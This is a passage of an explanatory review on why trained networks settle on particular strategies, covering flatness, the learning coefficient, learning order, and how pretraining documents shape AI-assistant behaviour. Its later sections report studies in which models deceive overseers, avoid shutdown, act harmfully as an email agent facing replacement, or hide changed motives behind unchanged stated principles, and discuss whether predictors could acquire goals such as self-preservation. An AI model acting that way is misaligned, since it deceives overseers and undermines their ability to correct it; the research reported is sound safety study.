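The theorem covers plain gradient descent that starts at a perfect minimum, takes tiny steps and uses fresh data at every step. Developers of large models use optimisers such as AdamW and stop training well above the entropy floor, where the ordinary gradient still moves the weights, so only experiments can show whether the drift matters there. In one of the team's models, trained by plain gradient descent on sentences from an artificial grammar, the trace fell from 22.8 to 7.8 after the loss had levelled off. In a small model trained on real web text, it fell only from 14.4 to 13.7.

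In one case the team connected flatness to a particular strategy. One of their two hand-built bracket networks counts brackets, and the other memorises the answers using many random units. They proved that the flattest network of this design that predicts perfectly also transfers to the counting task, with at most a 2⁻ⁿ chance of failure after n examples. The counting network needs only two units, at most one of which is active at a time. In the memorising network, many units are active together and their outputs largely cancel. Small changes to the weights upset this cancellation, which makes the minimum sharper.

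### Why flatness depends on how weights are scaled

The main objection is that two networks can compute the same function and have very different traces. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for networks of rectified units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. If we multiply the weights leading into such a unit by 10 and divide the weights leading out of it by 10, its effect on the network stays the same. But the curvature falls by a factor of 100 along the incoming weights and rises by the same factor along the outgoing weights. With one weight of each kind and a curvature of 4 along both, the trace goes from 8 to about 400. A larger factor can make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions.

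Liu and colleagues reply that training is unlikely to produce such lopsided networks, because layers that start balanced tend to stay balanced. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead proposes multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights, so that the two factors of 100 cancel.

*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that even without artificial rescaling, continued training made an image classifier's minimum flatter while its function and training error stayed the same. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found both sharp and flat models that generalised perfectly on artificial tasks.

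There is better evidence that flatness affects how much a model forgets during further training. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained models with an optimiser called SAM, which moves the weights a short way in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. They then fine-tuned models of 60 million parameters on computer code. The SAM model's pretraining loss rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an AdamW model that had learned the code equally well. SAM models also forgot less when the base models had equal pretraining loss.

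The same experiments complicate the claim that longer training leads to flatter minima. AdamW models became more fragile as pretraining continued, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues' result would suggest. Their theorem doesn't strictly apply, since the experiments used a different optimiser and the loss was still falling, but both are also true of nearly all large models.

Flatness also doesn't improve every result. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), flatter models tended to keep more of their general ability to follow instructions, while sharper ones tended to do better on the fine-tuning task.

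### Simplicity and the learning coefficient

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple functions before complicated ones, or instead of them. To test this idea, researchers need a definition of "simple" that applies to a network. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory provides one based on how much the weights can change while the network still fits the data about equally well.

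Take all the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight w with loss w², the values of w whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, λ is 1/4, and if the weight has no effect on the loss, λ is 0. With two weights and a loss of (u + v)², only the sum matters, so λ is still 1/2. If the data fix every weight in a network, λ is half the number of weights. λ is lower at a minimum where the weights can change more without raising the loss much, and researchers call such a minimum more degenerate.

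Rescaling the weights changes the constant c but not the exponent, so λ avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection in principle.

Bayes' rule then turns λ into a prediction about which solution should win. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and multiplies it by the probability that this setting gives to the data. The total for a region of weight space depends on how well the settings in it fit and how many of them fit well. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this total. For n samples it is approximately

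F = n·L + λ·ln n

where L is the loss at the region's minimum. The second term arises because, after n samples, only settings within about 1/n of the minimum remain plausible. They fill a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ·ln n. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability.

Suppose a complex strategy has a loss 0.001 nats lower than a simple one, but a λ that is 50 higher.

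| Samples | Advantage from lower loss (0.001·n) | Penalty for complexity (50·ln n) | More probable strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | Simple |
| 670,000 | 670 | 671 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | Complex |

Training favours the complex strategy only after about 670,000 samples. If the two strategies had equal loss, training would favour the simple one at every sample size, by a margin that grows with the number of samples.

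The formula can be applied to the addition shortcut that adds 0.00005 nats per token. If exact addition had a λ 50 higher than the shortcut's, it would become more probable after about 17 million tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For the shortcut to remain more probable at that point, exact addition would need a λ about 2.5 million higher. If training followed this formula with every token as a sample, there would be very little optimisation slack.

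### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

Training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because gradient descent does not draw weights from the Bayesian distribution. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this difference while using the crossover rule to argue that training could settle on a simple but unintended solution. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) says that training real networks probably does not sample from this distribution. Even a procedure designed to sample from it would take unrealistically long to explore all the regions.

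*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which gradient descent would approximate Bayesian sampling: small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and gradient noise that varies little as the weights change. In the flatness proof, by contrast, the noise vanishes along the valley floor, so the weights drift in one direction there instead of wandering as a Bayesian sampler would.

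The two processes can still favour similar solutions. In *Almost Bayesian* (2025), many small networks were trained to separate two groups of points, and their solutions clustered at low values of λ. The clusters matched the approximate Bayesian probabilities only after tempering, which adjusts how strongly a distribution concentrates on its most likely outcomes. The number of training steps is therefore not a direct substitute for n, and the crossover calculation is more useful for its direction than for its numbers.

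### Tests on transformers

Researchers estimate λ by randomly changing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises, as Carroll and colleagues did for their regression models. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate throughout the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off.

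In the first stage, up to step 900, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. By step 17,000 it had formed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The team found no notable change in the last stage.

The stages therefore mostly coincide with changes of strategy, although researchers chose which changes to look for. The theory also does not easily explain why λ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, because in its standard examples a lower loss comes with a higher λ. Hoogland and colleagues leave this fall unexplained and do not claim to have shown that changes in λ cause changes in the model.

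Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this more directly by trying to control which algorithm a small transformer learned for deciding whether brackets were correctly nested. The training data contained no strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model could therefore classify all the training data correctly either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. On the missing strings, a model that checks nesting scores near 1, while one that compares counts scores near 0.

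The team looked for training examples that affected λ differently for the two algorithms, generated more examples like them, and trained 100 new models on each dataset. Both algorithms give the same answers on the added examples, so the examples do not directly contradict either one.

- On the original data, the average score on the missing strings was 0.310, and most models compared counts.
- Adding strings that were correctly nested except for extra closing brackets at the end raised λ for the nesting algorithm and hardly changed it for counting. All 100 models then compared counts, with an average score of 0.004.
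- Adding strings with almost equal counts was meant to raise λ for counting. It lowered λ for both algorithms instead, but more for nesting, and the average score rose to 0.497.

The proportion of models using each algorithm moved in the intended direction both times, even though the team was wrong about one of the changes in λ. This is good evidence that λ is relevant to which algorithm a model learns. But the added examples also change the gradients from the first step, so they could have affected the outcome in another way. Wang and Murfet describe the link between training and Bayesian probabilities as a hypothesis.

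Even measuring λ is difficult for larger models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, completes brackets. They found that the standard random moves changed each weight by several times its typical size and altered the model's predictions, so the resulting estimates of λ did not describe the region immediately around the trained solution.

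With smaller moves, ranking the model's 144 components by λ agreed fairly well with ranking them by how much disabling each one changed the predictions (a correlation of 0.64). On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. The study shows that λ partly reflects which components a computation uses, but it doesn't test the theory's main claim, so it doesn't show that training chose this computation because its λ was low.

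### Free energy and later adaptation

Free energy may also help explain why models with equal loss differ after further training. In *Leveraging Free Energy in Pretraining Model Selection for Improved Fine-tuning*, Munn and Wei (2024) use the pretraining data to compute the free energy of the weights near a pretrained model. A low value means that many nearby weight settings also predict that data well.

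They define a second free energy on the data of a new task. A low value means that fine-tuning can reach many good settings. They prove that the first free energy limits the second when there is a lot of data. The proof assumes that every example is at most a fixed number of times as likely in the new task as in pretraining, so it doesn't apply to tasks with material that pretraining never covers.

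In their experiments, larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each update over to the next) lowered the pretraining free energy and improved accuracy on new tasks. Watts and colleagues also found that larger steps in pretraining reduced later forgetting, even when they raised the pretraining loss. According to the free energy formula, a model with a higher loss can still be the better starting point if its λ is low enough. This is one possible reason Han and colleagues got better fine-tuned models from stronger weight decay.

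### The order in which models learn

Flatness and free energy are both ways to compare finished solutions. But a network has to build its strategy in small steps from what it has already learned, so the order of learning could also determine which strategy it ends up with.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed the implicit curriculum hypothesis, that language models learn skills in a stable order, with complex skills coming after their components. They tested checkpoints saved during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One simple task might be to turn "run" into "running" and another to put a word in capitals, and the composite task would be to turn "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded 80%.

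Skills appeared in a similar order across models. Over 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64, even for models trained on quite different text. Copying came early, followed by changes of case and word form, then translation, and finally multi-step tasks. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite skill appeared no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both.

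Much of this agreement may exist only because some tasks are harder than others for any model. The similarity between models dropped substantially when the team instead measured how soon each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. The order in which skills appear also does not show which method a model uses for any of them.

The stable order fits the idea that early skills support later ones but doesn't prove it, since a simple skill could come first without the complex one using it. Hoogland and colleagues found better evidence by looking inside a language model. The attention heads that later formed the induction circuit began passing information to each other while the model was still learning common phrases, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of the circuit. Singh and colleagues' layer transplant is more direct evidence that one strategy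 can help another form.

An early strategy can also block a later one by removing the errors that would have driven learning. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the right answer's score has a size of 1 minus the probability the model already gives that answer. A heuristic that raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.99 on most sums therefore shrinks the gradient on those sums from 0.5 to 0.01, which weakens the training signal for exact addition by a factor of 50. The signal stays strong only on sums where the heuristic fails. For one-column lookahead, these are the sums whose tens digits add up to 9.

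An early method that still makes common mistakes therefore rarely blocks other methods completely. Singh and colleagues observed an extreme case, in which copying never appeared in some networks because the memory-based strategy had already formed.

### Where the explanations disagree

| | Flatness | Free energy | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two strategies with equal loss is likelier | The one with less curvature | The one with lower λ | The one whose parts form first |
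| Effect of much longer training | Drift to flatter weights | Change to a lower loss, even at a higher λ | The early strategy stays if few errors remain |
| Closest it has come to predicting a strategy | A theorem about bracket networks | Small bracket transformers | The order of skills in models of up to 13 billion parameters |

Flatness and λ can rank solutions in opposite orders. Suppose the loss at one solution has a curvature of 100 along one weight and 0 along another, while at a second solution it has a curvature of 1 along both. The traces are 100 and 2, so the second solution is much flatter. But λ is 1/2 for the first and 1 for the second, so with enough data the first has the lower free energy.

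Ji and colleagues found a difference of this kind in Pythia-1B's bracket circuit. During training, a measure equivalent to the trace tended to change with the components' importance (a correlation of 0.56), while a count of constrained directions hardly did (0.09).

Free energy and the order of learning differ most clearly in what they imply about strategies that emerge late in training. Given enough data, the free energy formula always favours the better predictor. But if an early heuristic has removed nearly all the training signal, gradient descent may never find that predictor. This is another possible reason why some of Carroll and colleagues' regression models never switched to memorisation.

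None of these studies predicted, before training, which of two algorithms a large language model would use. The implicit curriculum study came closest in scale. It predicted how accuracy on a held-out composite task changed during training, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. However, it made these predictions after training, from the same model's progress on similar tasks, and it did not predict which method the model would use.

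Wang and Murfet predicted how the choice between two algorithms would shift, but they first needed trained examples of both, because λ is a property of particular weights. Making the same kind of prediction about addition in a large model would require training versions that use each method, or showing that measurements on small models carry over. They may not carry over, since changing a network's width in the small tasks was enough to change which strategy it learned.

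## How training data and objectives change the choice

Developers can influence which strategy a model learns by changing the training text or the training objective. The clearest tests use a task that two known rules fit equally well, then change the text or the objective and see which rule the model learns.

### Two rules for forming a question

The statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes a question when "does" moves to the front. This result fits both a word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, and a sentence-structure rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary. The rules give different questions for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", which the word-order rule turns into "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

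Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small transformers from scratch on 50,000 statement-question pairs that fit both rules. In another 50,000 examples, the models only had to copy a statement. Some of these statements were like the one about the singing walrus, so the models had seen such sentences but never their question forms. The researchers then tested which auxiliary the models put first when turning such a sentence into a question. A model that followed the word-order rule would score 0% on this test, and one that followed the structure rule would score 100%.

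The team compared five training objectives. Ordinary language modelling, which counts the loss on every token of the statement and the question, averaged about 75% accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of English question over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100%. The other objectives did worse, although all of them scored close to 100% on familiar kinds. The next best used the same type of network but counted only the loss on the output. It averaged at most 60% on the English questions, though it matched language modelling on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones.

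Having to predict the statement itself therefore seems to help a model learn the structure rule. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that this rule is simpler once a model has to account for whole sentences and not just the first word of a question. On a related task, they compared artificial grammars on simplicity and fit to the text, a trade-off like the one in the loss-complexity formula. Transformers tended to learn the structure rule when a structured grammar had the better balance of the two, and failed to learn it when a word-by-word grammar did.

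Learning one rule, whether structure or word order, did not remove the other. After 15,000 training steps, one network chose the right auxiliary on 30% of the test sentences. By switching off some of its attention heads, the team found a subnetwork that followed the structure rule and scored 100%, and another that followed the word-order rule and scored 0% while still handling familiar sentences perfectly. The search used some of the test sentences, so it might have created these rules instead of finding them, but the same search on untrained networks found neither. The team could still find both subnetworks late in training. When they added 10,000 examples that fitted only the structure rule, the word-order subnetwork never formed.

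### Which sentences tip the balance

The objective had this effect only because of what was in the copying examples. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the language-modelling objective and varied the sentences that the model had to copy. The important sentences have centre embedding, in which another clause interrupts the main clause, as when "who doesn't sing" separates "the walrus" from its verb. To predict such a sentence, a model has to remember which noun goes with which verb. In right-branching sentences, the extra clause comes at the end, and the model can usually predict the next word from nearby words.

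None of the models trained from 50 random seeds learned the structure rule without centre-embedded sentences, but the models strongly favoured it when all the sentences in the copying task were centre-embedded. Every model scored 100% on familiar questions. The question examples alone would not explain the difference, because the sentences that caused it were in the copying task.

When the two kinds of sentence were mixed, the outcome depended on the seed. With 10% of the copied sentences right-branching, some runs settled on the structure rule and others on the word-order rule. Many settled on neither, and their accuracy on the test sentences kept rising and falling during training, even though the training loss and the accuracy on familiar sentences stayed steady and nearly the same for every seed.

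Variety mattered too, as it did in the regression experiments. When the centre-embedded sentences had fewer than five different structures, models applied the structure rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, models reliably applied the rule to new structures as well. But when the data was made up almost entirely of right-branching sentences, more variety made models commit to the word-order rule instead.

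### A shortcut that the objective invites

In the question task, both rules predict the training data perfectly. Next-token training can also lead a model to a method that predicts badly, even when a much better one exists. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed this with a path-finding task on a star-shaped graph.

The graph has a central node with several arms. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the centre and a goal, which is the far end of one arm. The model must write out the nodes from the centre to the goal. The only choice is the first step, because the path never branches after that. An easy way to make this choice is to trace the path from the goal back to the centre, then write it in reverse.

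During training, a language model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. When the task is to find a path through a graph whose edges are listed in the prompt, teacher forcing lets the model predict every node after the first step by finding the previous node in the list and copying the node it leads to. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's face.

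Once the model has learned the cheat, training on those later nodes no longer helps it learn to trace the path back. Only the first step still requires that, and the model gets a useful training signal there only when every operation is right. If it needs five operations in a row and has ten candidates for each, only one combination in 100,000 gives the right answer. Exact addition has the same problem, as described earlier, because no part of the method is useful until all of them are in place.

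The experiments matched this account. Transformers and Mamba models learned to fit 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about one time in five. GPT-2 Large, pretrained on text, did no better. When the experimenters supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

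The prompt fully determines the answer, so the lowest possible loss is zero and the failure shows up clearly in the loss on new graphs. With five arms of five nodes each, counting the centre, even a well-calibrated guess has an expected loss of log 5, or 1.61 nats, on the first step, which averages to 0.32 nats per token of the answer. In ordinary text, where such choices are rare, the failure would be as hard to see in the average loss as the addition shortcut is.

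### Ways around the shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two remedies. First, they wrote the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, which made the task easy because each node then follows from the one before. Second, they replaced the correct earlier nodes in the input with a placeholder to make the cheat impossible. Most models then couldn't fit even the training graphs, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned the task and solved new examples. These models learned the later nodes first, which suggests they were working back from the goal.

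They suspected that more complex planning would suffer from the same problem, and gave the example of a novelist who has to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve. They did not test this. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the problem is much narrower. He first confirmed that small transformers fail on graphs of only nine nodes, even with a constant supply of new examples. He then made the task learnable in several ways:

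- hiding some of the earlier nodes during training
- training the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the path, not only the next one
- training on branching trees and testing on stars
- training on arms of different lengths
- replacing the goal in the prompt with a random node from the correct arm

The last change adds easier versions of the first step but leaves the cheat available, since the model can still copy each later node from the list. When the named node is two steps from the centre, the model has to trace back only a short way, and it can progress from there to the full task. Frydenlund concludes that models need these intermediate problems and that blocking the cheat is not essential.

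His remedies worked less well as the arms became longer or more numerous, and none scaled to large graphs. The set-up also mattered a great deal. With Bachmann and Nagarajan's fixed set of graphs, larger range of node labels and prompt order, the random-node method succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) kept the fixed set of 200,000 graphs and trained models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. This helped, although the paper calls the evidence inconclusive.

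Researchers have shown these ways of changing a model's strategy only in small models trained on one or two artificial tasks. The question-forming models had at most 25 million parameters, and even GPT-2 Large has under a billion. Qin and colleagues warn that their results may not hold at larger scale or when a model learns many tasks at once.

### Changing what the text says about AI

With larger models, experimenters have mostly changed the content of the training text and then measured behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it behave badly in the role of an AI assistant. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two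 were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic stories, articles and papers, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a temptation. The AI systems gave in to it in one model's synthetic texts and resisted it in the other's.

The test put the base models in 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice of two actions. One of the two was misaligned, such as deceiving an overseer or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The team wrote no documents for the rest.

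| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents have a large effect, which extends to scenarios they did not cover, while the negative documents have a small effect that does not extend to such scenarios. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% may reflect near-random choice more than a tendency towards bad behaviour. The team had the resources for only one training run per condition, and the error bars show variation across question wordings, not across seeds.

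This experiment also differs from the one on English questions in what it can show about internal strategies, because adding documents changes the true distribution of the text. Even a perfect predictor would then give different answers about what an AI does next. The result shows that pretraining text influences the assistant's behaviour, but not that the added text made the model switch between methods with the same loss.

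Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to follow instructions and to prefer better answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on positive documents. The model trained on text about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the model trained on ordinary text. They suggest that later training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to recognise it.

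The documents also worked when added late in the base model's training. When 500 million tokens of the positive ones were added in the last 1%, the misalignment rate after the later training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. OpenAI trained models on 340 million tokens of either the positive or the negative documents during midtraining, a stage between the main pretraining and fine-tuning. It then trained them by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In conversations, both kinds of document gave similar results,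 somewhat better than no documents. When the models acted as agents, their results did not differ significantly on average. The documents may therefore have made the subject of alignment more familiar without giving the model a lasting disposition.

### Ambiguous examples in large models

Another experiment recreates the problem of the two question rules in a larger model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained the same cheese preferences in different ways. The first copy's documents said the cheeses were preferred because they were affordable, and the second's said it was because they were American. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more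 pro-American positions on economics and culture. The fine-tuning examples fitted both values, and the earlier documents determined which one each copy extended to new subjects.

The method also reduced harmful behaviour when a model acted as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced. Training Qwen2.5-32B on documents explaining the intended principles, then fine-tuning it on simple conversations, cut the rate from 68% to 5%. Fine-tuning alone, on examples with written reasoning, cut it only to 48%. On a newer Qwen model of the same size, fine-tuning with reasoning matched this method, but only with much more fine-tuning.

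*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that later data can easily reverse this effect. The study used models with up to 110 billion parameters, which chose crews for trading ships. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. All were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the largest profit model chose profit 92% of the time.

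The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

The documents were also a weak substitute for fine-tuning examples. When the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules in general terms instead of demonstrating them.

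### Whether pretraining's choices survive further training

The mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback gives one reason to expect some of a base model's tendencies to last. In the standard version, a penalty keeps the trained model close to the base model, and the ideal result is

q_new(y | x) ∝ q_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. A base model that is three times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom" will keep that preference unless the reward favours "freedom".

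The reward can carry a preference from pretraining too. It usually comes from a reward model, which developers make by training an existing language model to score answers as people would. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and a Llama-based model to "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same human preferences.

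Over 27 positive prompts of this kind, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. Over 27 negative prompts, such as ones asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The same difference appeared in the probabilities of two small pretrained models, one from each family. It appeared again in reward models the researchers trained themselves on identical data, and proved hard to remove. Llama and Gemma differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of pretraining is responsible.

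Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its published training stages. They asked for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, and counted a model as biased if it gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. They also put the same question in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias "deep" if the favourite answer usually came back in these situations and "shallow" if it did not. After its first round of fine-tuning, Olmo chose the monarch butterfly every time when asked directly and in 93% of the situations. It chose 42 as its random number 73% of the time when asked directly, but in 13% of the situations.

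| Stage of Olmo 3 | Prompts with a deep bias | Prompts with a shallow bias |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After fine-tuning on example conversations | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all further training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

The share of deep biases stayed nearly constant after fine-tuning, but some of the biases themselves changed. Vo and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model had the same favourite answer as the base model on 62.3% of the prompts with the deepest biases, but on only 20.7% of those with the shallowest.

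Vo and colleagues also report that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones. Extra fine-tuning for variety reduced deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But there were fewer deep biases to begin with, and if the extra training started from the fine-tuned model in the table, it removed about two-fifths of each kind. Changing the prompt instead reduced deep biases by 1.6 points and shallow ones by 5.8, or 15% and 23% of them if the starting point was the same. This is better evidence that deep biases are harder to remove, at least without changing the weights.

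## Whether the gap leaves room for a model with goals of its own

A model that always picks the monarch butterfly has a bias, but not necessarily a goal. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, count a system as an agent, roughly, if it prefers some futures to others, works out what its actions would lead to, and acts to get what it prefers. Base models often write about such agents, because their training text is full of people and fictional characters. The worry is that a base model could itself be an agent with a goal unrelated to text, and predict well only because good predictions serve that goal. The loss can't rule this out, because it measures the predictions and not the reasons for them.

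### What a pretrained predictor might be

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists nine things that a capable language model could be. For the more plausible ones, it describes the model's "camera", the part of the world the model tracks in order to compute its output. If a model has learned to predict its data source, the camera is the whole process that turns events into web pages and web pages into training text. A model secretly trying to produce paperclips (a stock example of a pointless goal) would instead track the number of paperclips.

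Models that predict the training text equally well can behave differently on new prompts, such as a news report dated ten years after the training text ends.

| What the model is | How it would probably continue the report |
|---|---|
| A loose collection of heuristics, or a model of which tokens follow which | With phrases common in news reports, and with mistakes where no rule fits |
| An agent pursuing a proxy, such as grammatical text | With grammatical sentences, whether or not they are likely |
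| A simulator of individual writers | As some journalist in its repertoire would |
| A model of the world and of fixed sources of text | As the report would continue if it had appeared in those sources, perhaps as fiction |
| A general inductor, which considers every possible source | According to whichever source best explains the prompt, even a computer simulation |
| An agent minimising its own loss | With its best guess at what would follow if the report were in the training set |
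| An agent maximising its accuracy over the long run | Possibly with a poor prediction now, if that makes later text easier to predict |
| An agent with an unrelated goal | Accurately, unless another answer serves the goal better |

Hubinger and colleagues then narrow the list to models that can do general mental tasks at a human level or above. They drop heuristics because predicting people who plan requires some ability to optimise. They drop token transitions and simulators of individual writers because what people write depends on what happens around them. To predict a witness's statement about an accident, for example, a model has to represent the accident as well as the witness. They drop the agent that pursues grammatical text because it should eventually predict worse than a real predictor, and further training should remove the difference.

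That last argument assumes there is little slack. The list also treats each candidate as a description of the whole model, but experiments have found different methods for different tasks. Llama3-8B seems to do much of its arithmetic with heuristics, and the Othello networks combine local rules with a representation of the board. A large model could well be a mixture of the candidates.

These objections don't affect a broader sense of "simulator". Marks and colleagues describe a view on which the model is like the laws of physics, which determine what people do but have no aims. On this view, a base model could write out a murderer's plan in detail without sharing the murderer's goal. This is close to the account of the model as a predictor of the world, and in both the goals belong to the characters.

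### The case that goals could arise

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online supplement to their book, they give three reasons why a predictor could have goals of its own. First, a predictor has limited computing power, so it probably needs internal mechanisms that steer its attention to the most relevant parts of a problem. Second, acting on the world can make prediction easier, as when a scientist designs an experiment. Third, a system that becomes very good at prediction is unlikely to care only about prediction, and they expect it to end up with strange, unintended aims.

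Hubinger and colleagues accept the first reason. A model predicting tomorrow's posts on a web forum can't work through everything happening in the world, so it has to choose what to represent in detail. They conclude that any competent predictor will be an optimiser in some sense, and they see two dangers in this. While searching for a program to solve part of its problem, the model might find and run one with an aim of its own. Or it might try to rearrange the outside world to improve its predictions.

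Still, a network that attends to the right noun earlier in a long sentence is only directing its own computation, which is very different from having aims about the world. The scientist's experiment has no counterpart in ordinary pretraining, because the model can't choose what to observe next. The third reason is harder to answer, because any aims a model has are part of its internal strategy, and its predictions don't determine that strategy. This makes other aims possible but doesn't make them likely. Yudkowsky and Soares call the point moot for current systems, because developers now also train them to complete tasks.

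A more ordinary source of goals is the training text. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think that training a model to imitate what people write plausibly leads it to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. They distinguish predicting what an agent will do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence events. A base model is only predicting an agent when it continues a prisoner's plea with "I don't want to die", or when it predicts that an AI in a story will resist shutdown. Tice and colleagues changed predictions of the second kind by adding documents to the training text. The distinction becomes less clear once software acts on the model's output, because a predicted attempt to avoid shutdown can then become a real one.

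### Thinking in order to predict people, or by predicting them

Whether a model's goals would be human ones depends partly on how it predicts humans. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that predicting a writer is harder than being that writer. A writer can easily make up nonsense words or make errors, but a predictor has to work out which word comes next and know the writer well enough to foresee the errors. Because predicting humans is a different task from being human, he would be surprised if models ended up thinking as humans do.

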